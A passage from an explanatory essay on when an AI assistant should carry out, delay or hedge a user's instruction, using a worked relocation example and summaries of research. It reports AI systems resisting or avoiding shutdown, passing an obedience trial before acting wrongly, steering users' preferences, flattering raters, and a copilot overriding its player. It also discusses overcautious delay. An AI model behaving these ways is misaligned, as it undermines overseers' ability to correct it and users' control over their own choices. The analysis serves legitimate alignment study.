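If she cannot withdraw the letters, a short delay can give some of the same protection, provided that someone other than the assistant uses it to check them. Suppose the assistant shows her the drafts and says it will send them in a week. If she catches half of the mistakes in that time, the result is 80 points, after subtracting the five lost by waiting. A second week in which she caught half of the remaining mistakes would raise this to 82.5. A third would prevent another 3.75 points of expected loss but lose five to the delay, so the assistant should send the letters after two weeks. The possibility of a faulty model therefore justifies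 a pause before an irreversible step, but only until further checking is unlikely to catch enough mistakes to make up for the delay.

Keeping a wide range of options open also offers some protection, as Turner and colleagues found in simulation. They compared an agent that pursued only the reward it was given with one that was also penalized for changing how well it could achieve 20 randomly generated goals. Both were scored on a true goal they didn't know, which replaced their original objective after ten of the 20 steps. In a small grid where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalized agent did better for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In another, where an agent could bump into a moving person, it did better for 49%, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. The penalized agent also stayed nearly as able as the other to pursue the exact opposite of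 what the designers wanted. Because the correction always arrived halfway through, the tests support keeping options open when a correction is coming, but they don't cover cases where none ever comes.

Correctability is harder to build than the calculation suggests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. In Carey's examples, a system that knows it must obey a shutdown command may avoid situations in which anyone can give one. If designers reward it for shutting down, it may shut down even when working properly. If they compensate it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make it do so.

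The trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues propose will not catch every fault either. Carey imagines a system that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same thing. Similarly, an assistant might file the leases on the woman's flat and her garage under one heading, "lease". Whenever she was about to ask it to end the garage lease, it would correctly predict "end the lease" and so pass the trial. Once it was acting on its own, it could end the lease on her flat.

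Carey would like a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system would need no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. For an assistant that sends letters, a modest equivalent would be a cancel button enforced by the mail program, so the woman can stop a letter even when the assistant is certain she wants to send it.

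## What a possible change of mind demands now

By waiting, the assistant can learn what the woman wants now, but not what she hasn't yet come to want. It can only estimate how likely she is to change her mind, such as from how often she has dropped similar plans.

### An aim that may not last

Suppose the assistant is certain that she now wants to live in Leeds, so p = 1. Moving subtracts 100 points at once, for the removal firm, the deposit and the broken lease. It then gives her 10 points a week for as long as she still wants to be there. Each week there is a chance h that she stops wanting to be there, and moving back then subtracts 50 points. These figures replace the single score of 100 in the original table, because it now matters how long the benefits last. A benefit is also worth 0.1% less for each week she waits for it.

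Let S be the expected value of everything that follows the initial payment. In an average week she gains 10 points and loses 50h. At the end of the week the same stream lies ahead of her, except that it is worth 0.1% less for coming later and has a chance h of having ended. So

S = 10 − 50h + (1 − 0.001 − h)S,

which gives

S = (10 − 50h) / (0.001 + h).

| Weekly chance of a change (h) | How long the aim lasts on average | Value of the stream (S) | Value of moving (S − 100) |
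|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 weeks | 3,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 50 weeks | 429 | 329 |
| 0.05 | 20 weeks | 147 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 10 weeks | 50 | −50 |

The move stops being worthwhile when h reaches about 0.066, which means an aim that lasts 15 weeks on average. Above that level, the assistant should look for a smaller or more reversible commitment. She could take a furnished room in Leeds. Setting it up subtracts 20 points, living there adds 6 a week, and leaving subtracts 10. At h = 0.1, the room is worth about 30 points, while the full move loses 50. At h = 0.02, the room is worth 256, which is less than the full move. The room becomes the better choice once h passes about 0.033.

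### When waiting helps

If h is constant, waiting a week leaves the assistant with the same problem. At h = 0.02, she misses 9 points from each week not spent in Leeds but gains about 2 on average, because she might change her mind before losing the 100 points. Each week of waiting therefore results in a net loss of about 7 points. At h = 0.1, the full move is a bad idea today and will be just as bad next month.

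Waiting can help if wishes that have lasted are less likely to change. Suppose half of her plans to move are passing enthusiasms, with a one-in-five chance of fading each week, and the other half are settled wishes, with a weekly chance of h = 0.02. Acting on a passing enthusiasm loses 100 points on average and acting on a settled wish gains 329, so sending the letters at once is worth about 114. Each week that the wish survives multiplies the odds that it is settled by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Another week of waiting is worthwhile until the odds pass 2.9 to 1, after six weeks. Waiting six weeks and then acting if she still wants to go is worth about 132 points. Waiting half a year is worth only 94, less than acting on the first day.

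During those six weeks the assistant does learn how firmly she holds the wish, which is a fact about her present state, but it might learn this sooner by asking her. If she has given a clear instruction, delaying six weeks for her own good is the sort of paternalism Groll objects to, unless she asked for a cooling-off period herself.

### If her aims keep changing

Now suppose that her aim changes again and again, and that she tells the assistant each time. Write W(s, g) for the value of being in situation s with current goal g, R(s, g) for this week's reward, and γ for the discount factor. If the assistant's action leads to situation s′, then

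W(s, g) = R(s, g) + γ[(1 − h) W(s′, g) + h E[W(s′, g′)]],

where E averages over the goals g′ that she might adopt next. The last term is a reason to keep other options open. It never disappears, because another change may always follow the latest one. But it carries only the weight h, and the assistant collects the reward for her current goal in full every week. This supports a lasting weight on flexibility beside the pursuit of the current goal, and it gives no support to holding back from that goal. The conclusion is an inference from the model and not an established theorem. Turner and colleagues' similar-looking result assumes that the goal never changes.

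The weight determines how much it is worth giving up to make moving back easier. If a month-to-month tenancy in Leeds would make moving back a loss of 20 points instead of 50, it is worth giving up as much as 30h extra points a week for it, which is 0.6 points at h = 0.02 and 3 points at h = 0.1.

Researchers at DeepMind built a learning agent on a related idea. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the current task as one of a sequence of unknown tasks in the same surroundings. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want flowers in it. Apart from a factor for timing, their agent receives an extra reward of

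β Σ F(i) V(i, s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and V(i, s) is how well the agent could do that task starting from s. They set β as high as they can while still letting the agent complete its current task, so flexibility affects how the agent does the task and never whether it does it.

In one of the small grid worlds used to test this, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it aside or, more quickly, into a corner where it will stay for ever. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, so a reward for reversibility alone didn't distinguish between them, and the agent trained on it chose the corner. The future-task agent pushed the box aside. Similarly, ending the lease is irreversible however the assistant does it, but the assistant can still put her furniture in storage instead of throwing it out.

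In another test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a person who was going to eat it. The basic agent took the sushi off the belt, because once eaten it would be no use for any future task. An assistant that valued the woman's options in this way might try to stop her giving up the flat herself. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing the agent's options with those it would have had under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent then gains nothing by saving options that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that this works when actions have predictable results, but they leave open how to choose the default.

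Their β depends on how much the current task can tolerate, not on how likely a new task is. The agents they tested also treated every reachable situation as an equally likely future goal. An assistant that did the same could spend a lot of effort protecting options she will never want. The limit of 30h in the tenancy example avoids this if the assistant has a reasonable estimate of h.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

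So far, her aim has changed without the assistant causing it. An assistant can also cause such a change, and then it becomes unclear whose preferences the assistant should serve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget all that and order fast food. On Dworkin's account of autonomy, the later request takes priority if she makes it with a clear head. But suppose the designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant has made Alice content with eating badly, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

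Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the usual model of sequential decisions. The person has a "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and how she scores an event depends on that state. The assistant's actions can change this state as well as the world. Often no single course of action is best by the standards of every state she could reach, so someone has to decide which state's standards to use. They compare eight ways of making that choice.

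| Notion of alignment | Preferences that score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores her earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can lock her in, or leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the assistant | Can still reward unwanted influence, and gives up on helping her improve on her natural course |
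| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if they develop just as they would have without the assistant | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody judges correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
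| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Two of their examples show how the simpler notions fail. Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, but if he became one, he would want more conspiracy material. Under real-time reward, the first push scores −100 and every later one scores +100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Scoring by initial preferences would protect Bob, but not Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step then scores −10 by his new preferences.

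They also argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A system can then gain by flattering them or hiding what they would dislike.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to have, the result is at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other improves on. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out much else. Suppose the woman would come to love whichever city she lived in. If she stayed home, she would prefer that the letters stay in the drawer, so ParetoUD requires the assistant to keep them there, even though she has clearly asked it to send them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are so averse to risk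 that inaction is the only optimal policy in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

Their result gives little support to endless hedging, because they define influence by comparison with what would have happened had the assistant done nothing, which makes inaction harmless by definition. They acknowledge that this baseline is hard to pin down in practice. It is especially doubtful for an assistant that already handles someone's letters. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that people often take on values that suit their jobs, their culture and the friends they see most. If the assistant leaves the acceptance letter in the drawer, the woman keeps her old job and friends, and she may well come to want that life. Withholding help would then have shaped her preferences as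 surely as giving it, so the risk of influence is not in itself a reason to prefer delay.

### Advice for someone choosing for herself

Philosophers discussed this problem before AI researchers did. The reluctant poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which also describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit uses the case to explore the idea that a person who loses his central ideals becomes something like a different person, and that this later person cannot release the wife from a promise she made to the earlier one. On this view, an early instruction can outlast a competent change of mind, which Dworkin would deny. The view also applies only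 to changes far deeper than ceasing to like Leeds.

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers what someone should choose for her own good when her preferences depend on the choice. His example is a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so she will wish she had chosen differently either way. He answers that her feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading it. She should therefore compare how content she would be with marriage if she were married with how content she would be with single life if she were single.

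Bykvist's rule gives the woman in the Leeds example a usable question about her own future, but it is risky to give an assistant the same question. An assistant that can affect how she feels about her life could score well by making her content with anything, as Alice's assistant did.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values directing her own work slightly too much to be happy in the police. But police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and the police job would suit those later values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Pettigrew proposes that she treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves and choose by a weighted average of what they value. The second half of his book discusses how to set the weights.

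To apply his method to the original Leeds table, suppose the woman's present self scores the move at 100 and a future self, who will certainly exist, scores it at −100. If the present self gets a weight of 0.8, the move is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, the same as when p was 0.80. In that earlier case, though, waiting for decisive evidence raised the expected outcome to 80. Here there is no evidence to wait for, because the assistant already knows what both selves want, and they will still disagree next month. If anyone should set the weights, it is the woman, since they reflect how much she cares about the person she will become.

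Asking whether she would approve afterwards does not settle the matter. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to using this test for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. As Pettigrew explains in a later paper, a person may judge a nudge legitimate only because it changed her values. The same objection applies if an assistant cites her satisfaction with having moved or stayed.

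### How stable preferences are

A sensible value for h depends on how often people change their minds. Panel studies, which measure the same people repeatedly, have mostly looked at broad attitudes. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015) reports a two-year field study in which about 1,400 people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Overall choices did not change, and individuals were fairly consistent, with some exceptions. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2017), Thomas Dohmen and colleagues used long-running Dutch and German surveys and found that people become steadily less willing to take risks until about age 65.

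These studies suggest slow change, but they provide little evidence about particular plans. A woman's patience may barely change in two years while she changes her mind three times about moving to Leeds.

People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion*, published in 2013. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People of all ages thought they had changed a lot but expected to change relatively little.

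This evidence is open to two objections. The first is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed, since memories of a former self are unreliable. For personality, the researchers partly answered this by using a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to become more or less outgoing may sensibly predict that her score will stay the same, even though she fully expects to change, so her prediction need not be an illusion.

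Even if the illusion is real, it concerns change over decades. Suppose there is a 65% chance that the woman's wishes will change within ten years and she will no longer want to live in Leeds. Then h is about 0.002, and the move is worth around 3,200 points. Change that slow is a reason to avoid a 20-year commitment, but hardly a reason to delay the letters. The assistant should worry more about sudden enthusiasms, and her own record is a better guide to those than any population survey.

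### Following a change of mind

An assistant also has to follow a user's change of mind once she announces it. In 2026, three groups tested whether programs built on large language models do this.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentFlux, a test that turns tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and arithmetic problems, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The final task is always the original one, so the original marking scheme still applies. The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the mark. On 627 tasks, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more outdated information.

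Eight models then attempted the same 125 tasks, either stated once or spread over a changing conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59.2% of the tasks stated once and 18.4% in the hardest conversations. The other seven also lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. Conversation length alone does not explain the drop. Conversations with the same number of turns but no changes averaged 0.734, close to the 0.778 for tasks stated once, while the corresponding conversations with changes averaged 0.469.

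In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) distinguish three kinds of change. The simulated user may reveal a detail late, revise one she has already given, or switch to a related task. With two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Two revisions alone lowered it only to 97.0%, while two task switches lowered it to 87.5%. In software repair, the model scored 90% with two revisions, slightly above its 86% without any.

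The two studies seem to disagree about how much harm revisions do, probably because they tested different numbers of them. Tack and colleagues used two revisions, while the hardest conversations in the IntentFlux calibration averaged 37 turns and had several replaced or withdrawn requirements. An assistant should have little trouble when a woman changes the date of her move once. If she changes the date, the flat and the removal firm, and then withdraws a request to sell the sofa, the assistant may still sell it.

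Keeping an up-to-date record of what the user wants helps somewhat. A tool that Zhang and colleagues built to do this after each message raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model a perfect record raised it to 0.549, still well below 0.778. Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request to GPT 5.5 at every turn on database queries. With task switches, accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received a single complete request. So the models have some trouble both working out what the user now wants and acting on it even when told.

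*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that users make while an agent is already working on a website. The researchers interrupted 165 tasks about 60% of the way through. When the user corrected a mistake in her request, agents that never received the correction almost always failed. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, succeeded in just over half of the tasks within about 15 actions of receiving the correction.

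All three studies used simulated users, and newer models may do better. None tested hedging, because the agents did not have to decide whether to hold back in case the user changed her mind. The interruptions on the websites also never undid progress already made. An assistant could score perfectly on these tests and still sign a 20-year lease for someone who changes her mind every month, while one that kept every option open could still act on an instruction the user has since changed.

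In the model with h, each change of mind leads to a larger loss if the assistant is poor at following her changes. Suppose it misses her message that she wants to come home and keeps her in Leeds for ten more weeks, at a loss of 10 points a week. The loss from each change then rises from 50 points to 150, and at h = 0.02 the value of moving falls from 329 to 233. Delaying the move would not correct the fault, because the assistant could miss the next message just as easily.

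## What experiments show about the cost of holding back

Researchers have measured quantities related to c, q and L in games, programming tasks, simulated kitchens and questionnaires, often by comparing an assistant that acts on its best guess with one that preserves options or asks first. None of these experiments had an assistant wait weeks to follow a clear instruction, so the evidence about long delays is indirect.

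### Moving blocks without knowing the goal

In 2020, Du and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to help a simulated person stuck behind blocks too heavy for her to move. The robot could move the blocks and see where she was, but it did not know which square of the grid she wanted to reach. In one version, it kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities after each of her moves. In the other, it ignored her goal and moved blocks to increase the number of distinct situations that could follow.

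The table shows how often she reached her goal within 1,000 steps across 100 trials with random goals. The figures in brackets are the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| What the robot went by | She started in a corner | She started in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Two possible goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
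| Every square as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one, inferring the goal always worked and was faster than empowerment. If the list was wrong or very long, the person failed about half the time when starting from the centre. The robot sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. She then just stood beside it and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence of its mistake, so more patience would not have helped. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment then would have made the robot move the block away again.

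In this grid, ignoring the goal delayed her by one or two steps, while relying on a poor list of goals could make her fail the whole task. But the empowerment robot started moving blocks at once, which, like unlocking the door in Heitzig and Potham's test, opened options without closing any. We can therefore learn little from this result about when to send the Leeds letters. It does support doing whatever helps under either aim, such as finding out the notice period on her lease.

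### The lander that hovered

Du and colleagues also tried the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game most players find very hard. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program shares the controls, but it cannot see the flags and has to go by the player's last 20 inputs. One copilot learned only from the game's score for landing in the right place, while another also earned a bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated it by running ten random sequences of controls from each position and measuring how widely the end points varied.

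Each player flew 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. Their comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters. They rated it higher for making parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

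These results depended on keeping the bonus small. When it was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, probably because a craft in the air can still come down in many places, while one on the ground mostly stays put. The bonus therefore works against every landing. If it is large enough, it outweighs the reward for succeeding even when the player is clearly steering for the flags, because empowerment doesn't depend on her goal.

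The researchers decided how much the players' options should count by trying weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and counting successful landings. A weight of 0.001 worked best. This is a sensible way to tune a game, but it relied on the researchers knowing what the players wanted. A designer has no comparable score when a user is choosing between two cities.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applied the approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using a different measure. This measure estimates how much a person's actions influence what happens given how she actually behaves, so an option she never uses adds nothing. The new method did better than earlier ones on simpler tests. The paper also proves that increasing this "effective empowerment" raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average, if the assistant looks far enough ahead.

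That average covers every goal a person might have, and the proof assumes every outcome is equally likely to be the one she wants. An assistant that is 95% sure of one aim knows much more than that. The proof also requires that she can eventually reach any situation, which fits badly with irreversible choices. In the paper's example of the family whose children limit its holidays, what is good for the average goal is bad for the actual one.

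### Finishing only what is obvious

The best evidence from real users comes from a coding assistant. These assistants often suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair because part of it is based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop before making such a guess.

They took finished programs, cut each one off at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. The assistant then learned to suggest the longest continuation for which

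P(continuation | text so far) > 2^(−η),

where η is a number that the researchers chose. Suppose the language model gives the next piece of text a probability of 0.95, the piece after that 0.9, and the function that the programmer calls next 0.5. Multiplying these together gives 0.95, then about 0.86, then about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5 (η = 1), the assistant suggests the first two pieces and leaves the choice of function to her.

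The method relates to empowerment because predictable text gives the programmer little influence over what the program becomes. If the assistant writes that text, she spends her time on the choices that matter. The method doesn't require a list of her goals, but it still has to predict what she will type.

Eighteen people used this assistant and a baseline in a double-blind study, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new one more. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also report that people accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the baseline, a relative improvement of 31%, though they still turned down more than nine in ten. Because the assistant made fewer suggestions, people probably accepted about a fifth fewer in total, but they seem to have preferred getting fewer, better suggestions.

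The assistant that did less was more popular in this study, which someone could cite in favour of keeping options open. But it holds back only where the programmer is about to make a choice, and she makes it within seconds by typing the next word. The text after that becomes predictable again, so the assistant carries on and stops preparing for the functions she decided against.

Applied to the Leeds example, this method would have the assistant fill in the names, dates and reference numbers in the letters and leave her to write whether she accepts. Once she has written "I accept", the method would not make the assistant hold the letter back. The study therefore supports stopping at real decisions, but not hedging after the user has made them.

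It has limits even as evidence for stopping. Eighteen people is a small group, and a language model, not human programmers, wrote the training programs. The threshold also does not depend on L, so a predictable line that deletes a customer's records would pass as easily as a predictable comment. This does little harm when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but an assistant that sends letters by itself would need a threshold that rises with the stakes.

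Preserving one person's options can also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grids. They checked whether the bystander had less influence than if the assistant had moved at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities, this happened in 27% to 56% of grids when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred and pursued the user's goal. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander.

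So the harm is not unique to empowerment, which caused rather less of it in these grids. An assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment largely avoided the problem, but the user did significantly worse. Something similar happens in the Leeds case, where the employer cannot give the job to another applicant while the assistant keeps the offer open for her.

### When an answer comes too late

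An assistant can also start work on its best guess and ask questions along the way. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value as the work proceeds. They took 84 tasks with necessary information removed, such as what the user wanted produced or where to find the data. They supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the assistant would have asked. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the assistants assumed a different format unless told otherwise.

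The study covered more than 6,000 runs on three existing sets of tasks. The table shows the results when the missing information concerned the goal. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The percentages show when the information arrived, relative to the length of a normal run.

| Tasks | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
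| MCP-Atlas (short jobs with online tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at the 10% mark nearly doubled the success rate, but the benefit had disappeared by the 70% mark. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. The figures come from only 18 combinations of model and task.

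In software repair, by contrast, learning the goal even 90% of the way through raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that information arriving after the halfway point does more harm than never asking. In office work, the programs failed so often even with full instructions that timing made no clear difference.

Details about where to find the data lost their value more gradually. On MCP-Atlas, success was 0.46 when they arrived 10% of the way through the task, 0.36 when they arrived halfway through, and 0.33 when they never arrived. A program can often find which table holds the customer records by searching the database, but it can't find out what the user wants the records for that way.

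Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. An answer is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of the work so far that does not depend on the answer. In the Leeds example, an answer that settles the matter is worth ten points at the start and at most five once half of the assistant's work assumes the move.

The assistant should therefore ask before it takes the first step that depends on the answer. If it already has the answer, this argument gives it no reason to wait.

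The models themselves timed their questions poorly. In 300 further sessions of office work, the researchers told the models that important information might be missing and let them ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often did not accompany better results, as Claude completed 11% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 only 3%. The researchers consider these questions about goals late, but their standard comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, because timing hardly mattered in the office tasks.

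Newer models have replaced all three, along with DeepSeek V3.2, which the researchers tested only on MCP-Atlas. The researchers argue that the effect of timing depends mostly on the task, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But the models agreed most on the office tasks, where timing had almost no effect, so this agreement may only mean that the same tasks were hard for all of them. A newer model might recover from a late answer much better, or guess the goal correctly more often.

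### Asking less when mistakes are easy to correct

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests an assistant called REVOIR, which asks a question only when the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In one test, the assistant had to cook meals in a simulated home with more than 230 objects, for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Its score was the share of those preferences it satisfied.

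REVOIR satisfied about half of them, almost the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When the researchers showed it other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%, about six points more than the assistant that always asked. Some of that gain probably came from the examples rather than from better questions. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

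Each question in this test carried a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, yet REVOIR still asked few questions. Most of the always-asking assistant's questions therefore seem to have done almost nothing to improve the meal.

The other test used questions with several possible meanings. In one setup, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, a simulated user could reject the answer and say what was wrong with it. With a small language model, the version of REVOIR that scored best when answers were final asked 5.6 questions per query and scored 0.55 out of 1 for correctness. When the user could reject answers, REVOIR scored 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections combined. Every other method in that comparison needed more questions and corrections in total when the user could reject answers, because none accounted for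 answering as a way to learn what the user meant.

A variant that aimed only to reduce its uncertainty asked up to nine questions when answers were final, but scored just under 0.54. It kept asking after the answers had stopped improving its response. This is the clearest experimental result against treating doubt in itself as a reason to wait, because the two assistants differed only in whether they aimed to reduce uncertainty or to improve the outcome.

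Letting a model reason for longer did not have the same effect. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, and its answers did not consistently improve.

These results support the earlier suggestion that an assistant should commit sooner when the user can correct it. They probably overstate how well this works in practice, because the simulated user rejected wrong answers immediately. The woman in the Leeds example might not notice a wrong date in the letter to her landlord until he replies. Another language model played the user throughout, and human judges agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Like the rule Dong and colleagues tested, REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

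### How people decide whether to ask

An assistant that asks a question when a colleague would just do the job is likely to annoy people, so it helps to know how people choose between asking and acting. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people short scenes to respond to. In one, a customer asks a bartender what drinks the bar has. The bartender either is almost certain that the customer wants one kind of drink, such as a soft drink, or has no idea whether he wants a soft drink or a cocktail. The bar has either two or four drinks of each kind.

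When the bartender had no idea what the customer wanted and the list was long, people were more likely to ask. When the list was short, they tended to name everything on it instead, a compromise action that did not make the answer much longer.

The researchers explain these choices with expected regret, which equals the value of asking Howard's clairvoyant (ten points in the Leeds example). In their model, people become more likely to ask as expected regret rises past a soft threshold. The model fitted the answers better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of a long answer.

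A second experiment used instructions instead of questions. In one scenario, a friend said "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In scenarios with higher stakes, the participant might have to break down a door with a sledgehammer without being sure which door. The 118 people included in the analysis rated how likely they would be to ask or to act, on a scale from 0 to 100.

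Adding a second possibility raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but adding a third made no further difference. More serious consequences raised the rating by only four or five points. People's willingness to act straight away, however, kept falling as the number of possibilities grew. People seem to weigh both doubt and loss, but when deciding whether to ask, they seem to consider whether there is any doubt more than how much.

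These results do not show that people want to be asked whenever there is any doubt. Even the "low uncertainty" scenes had two identical cabinets, so a guess would be wrong half the time, far above the 5% doubt in the Leeds example. Participants also rated imagined situations, and the researchers did not vary how much trouble it was to ask. The researchers add that there is no obvious common scale for comparing a long answer with a broken door, which is also the main difficulty in choosing L for a real user.

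### What people do with their own options

People also hold back in their own decisions, sometimes to their disadvantage. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had participants play a computer game in which they earned small sums by clicking inside rooms behind different doors. In some versions, doors gradually shrank and then vanished if participants neglected them. Participants spent effort and money to keep these doors open even when the rooms behind them held little of interest. They still did so after gaining more experience, and when they knew what the rooms paid. In *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (2018), Navarro, Tran and Baz found a similar reluctance to let options vanish in a related but not identical game.

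Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that people kept options open mainly to avoid losing them, rather than because they wanted flexibility. This weakens one of the arguments for preserving options. Someone who regularly pays extra for refundable tickets may just dislike losing an option, and an assistant that copied her would repeat her mistake more persistently than she does.

Keeping a choice open may also make people enjoy what they chose less. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert studied photography students who had to choose which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later ended up liking their prints less than students who could not. People predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference, and in another of the studies most participants wanted to have it.

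If this holds for larger decisions, being able to reverse them has a drawback that the Leeds calculations leave out. To change the conclusion, her lower satisfaction would have to outweigh the 13.5 points gained, with the overconfident assistant, from being able to withdraw the letters. How people feel about a photograph is weak evidence of how she would feel about a city. Her satisfaction is also a doubtful guide to whether she chose well, because people who cannot go back have every reason to persuade themselves that they did.

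### Holding back for months

The longest tasks with a reported length ran to 121 actions by a program or 100 rounds of a computer game. None of the studies followed real users for months, so none measured c as the Leeds example uses it, such as how a month of silence affects an employer's patience. They did not measure q either, because the simulated users answered when asked or the researchers supplied the answer on a schedule. No experiment compared an assistant that carried out clear instructions with one that held off on them in case the user changed her mind.

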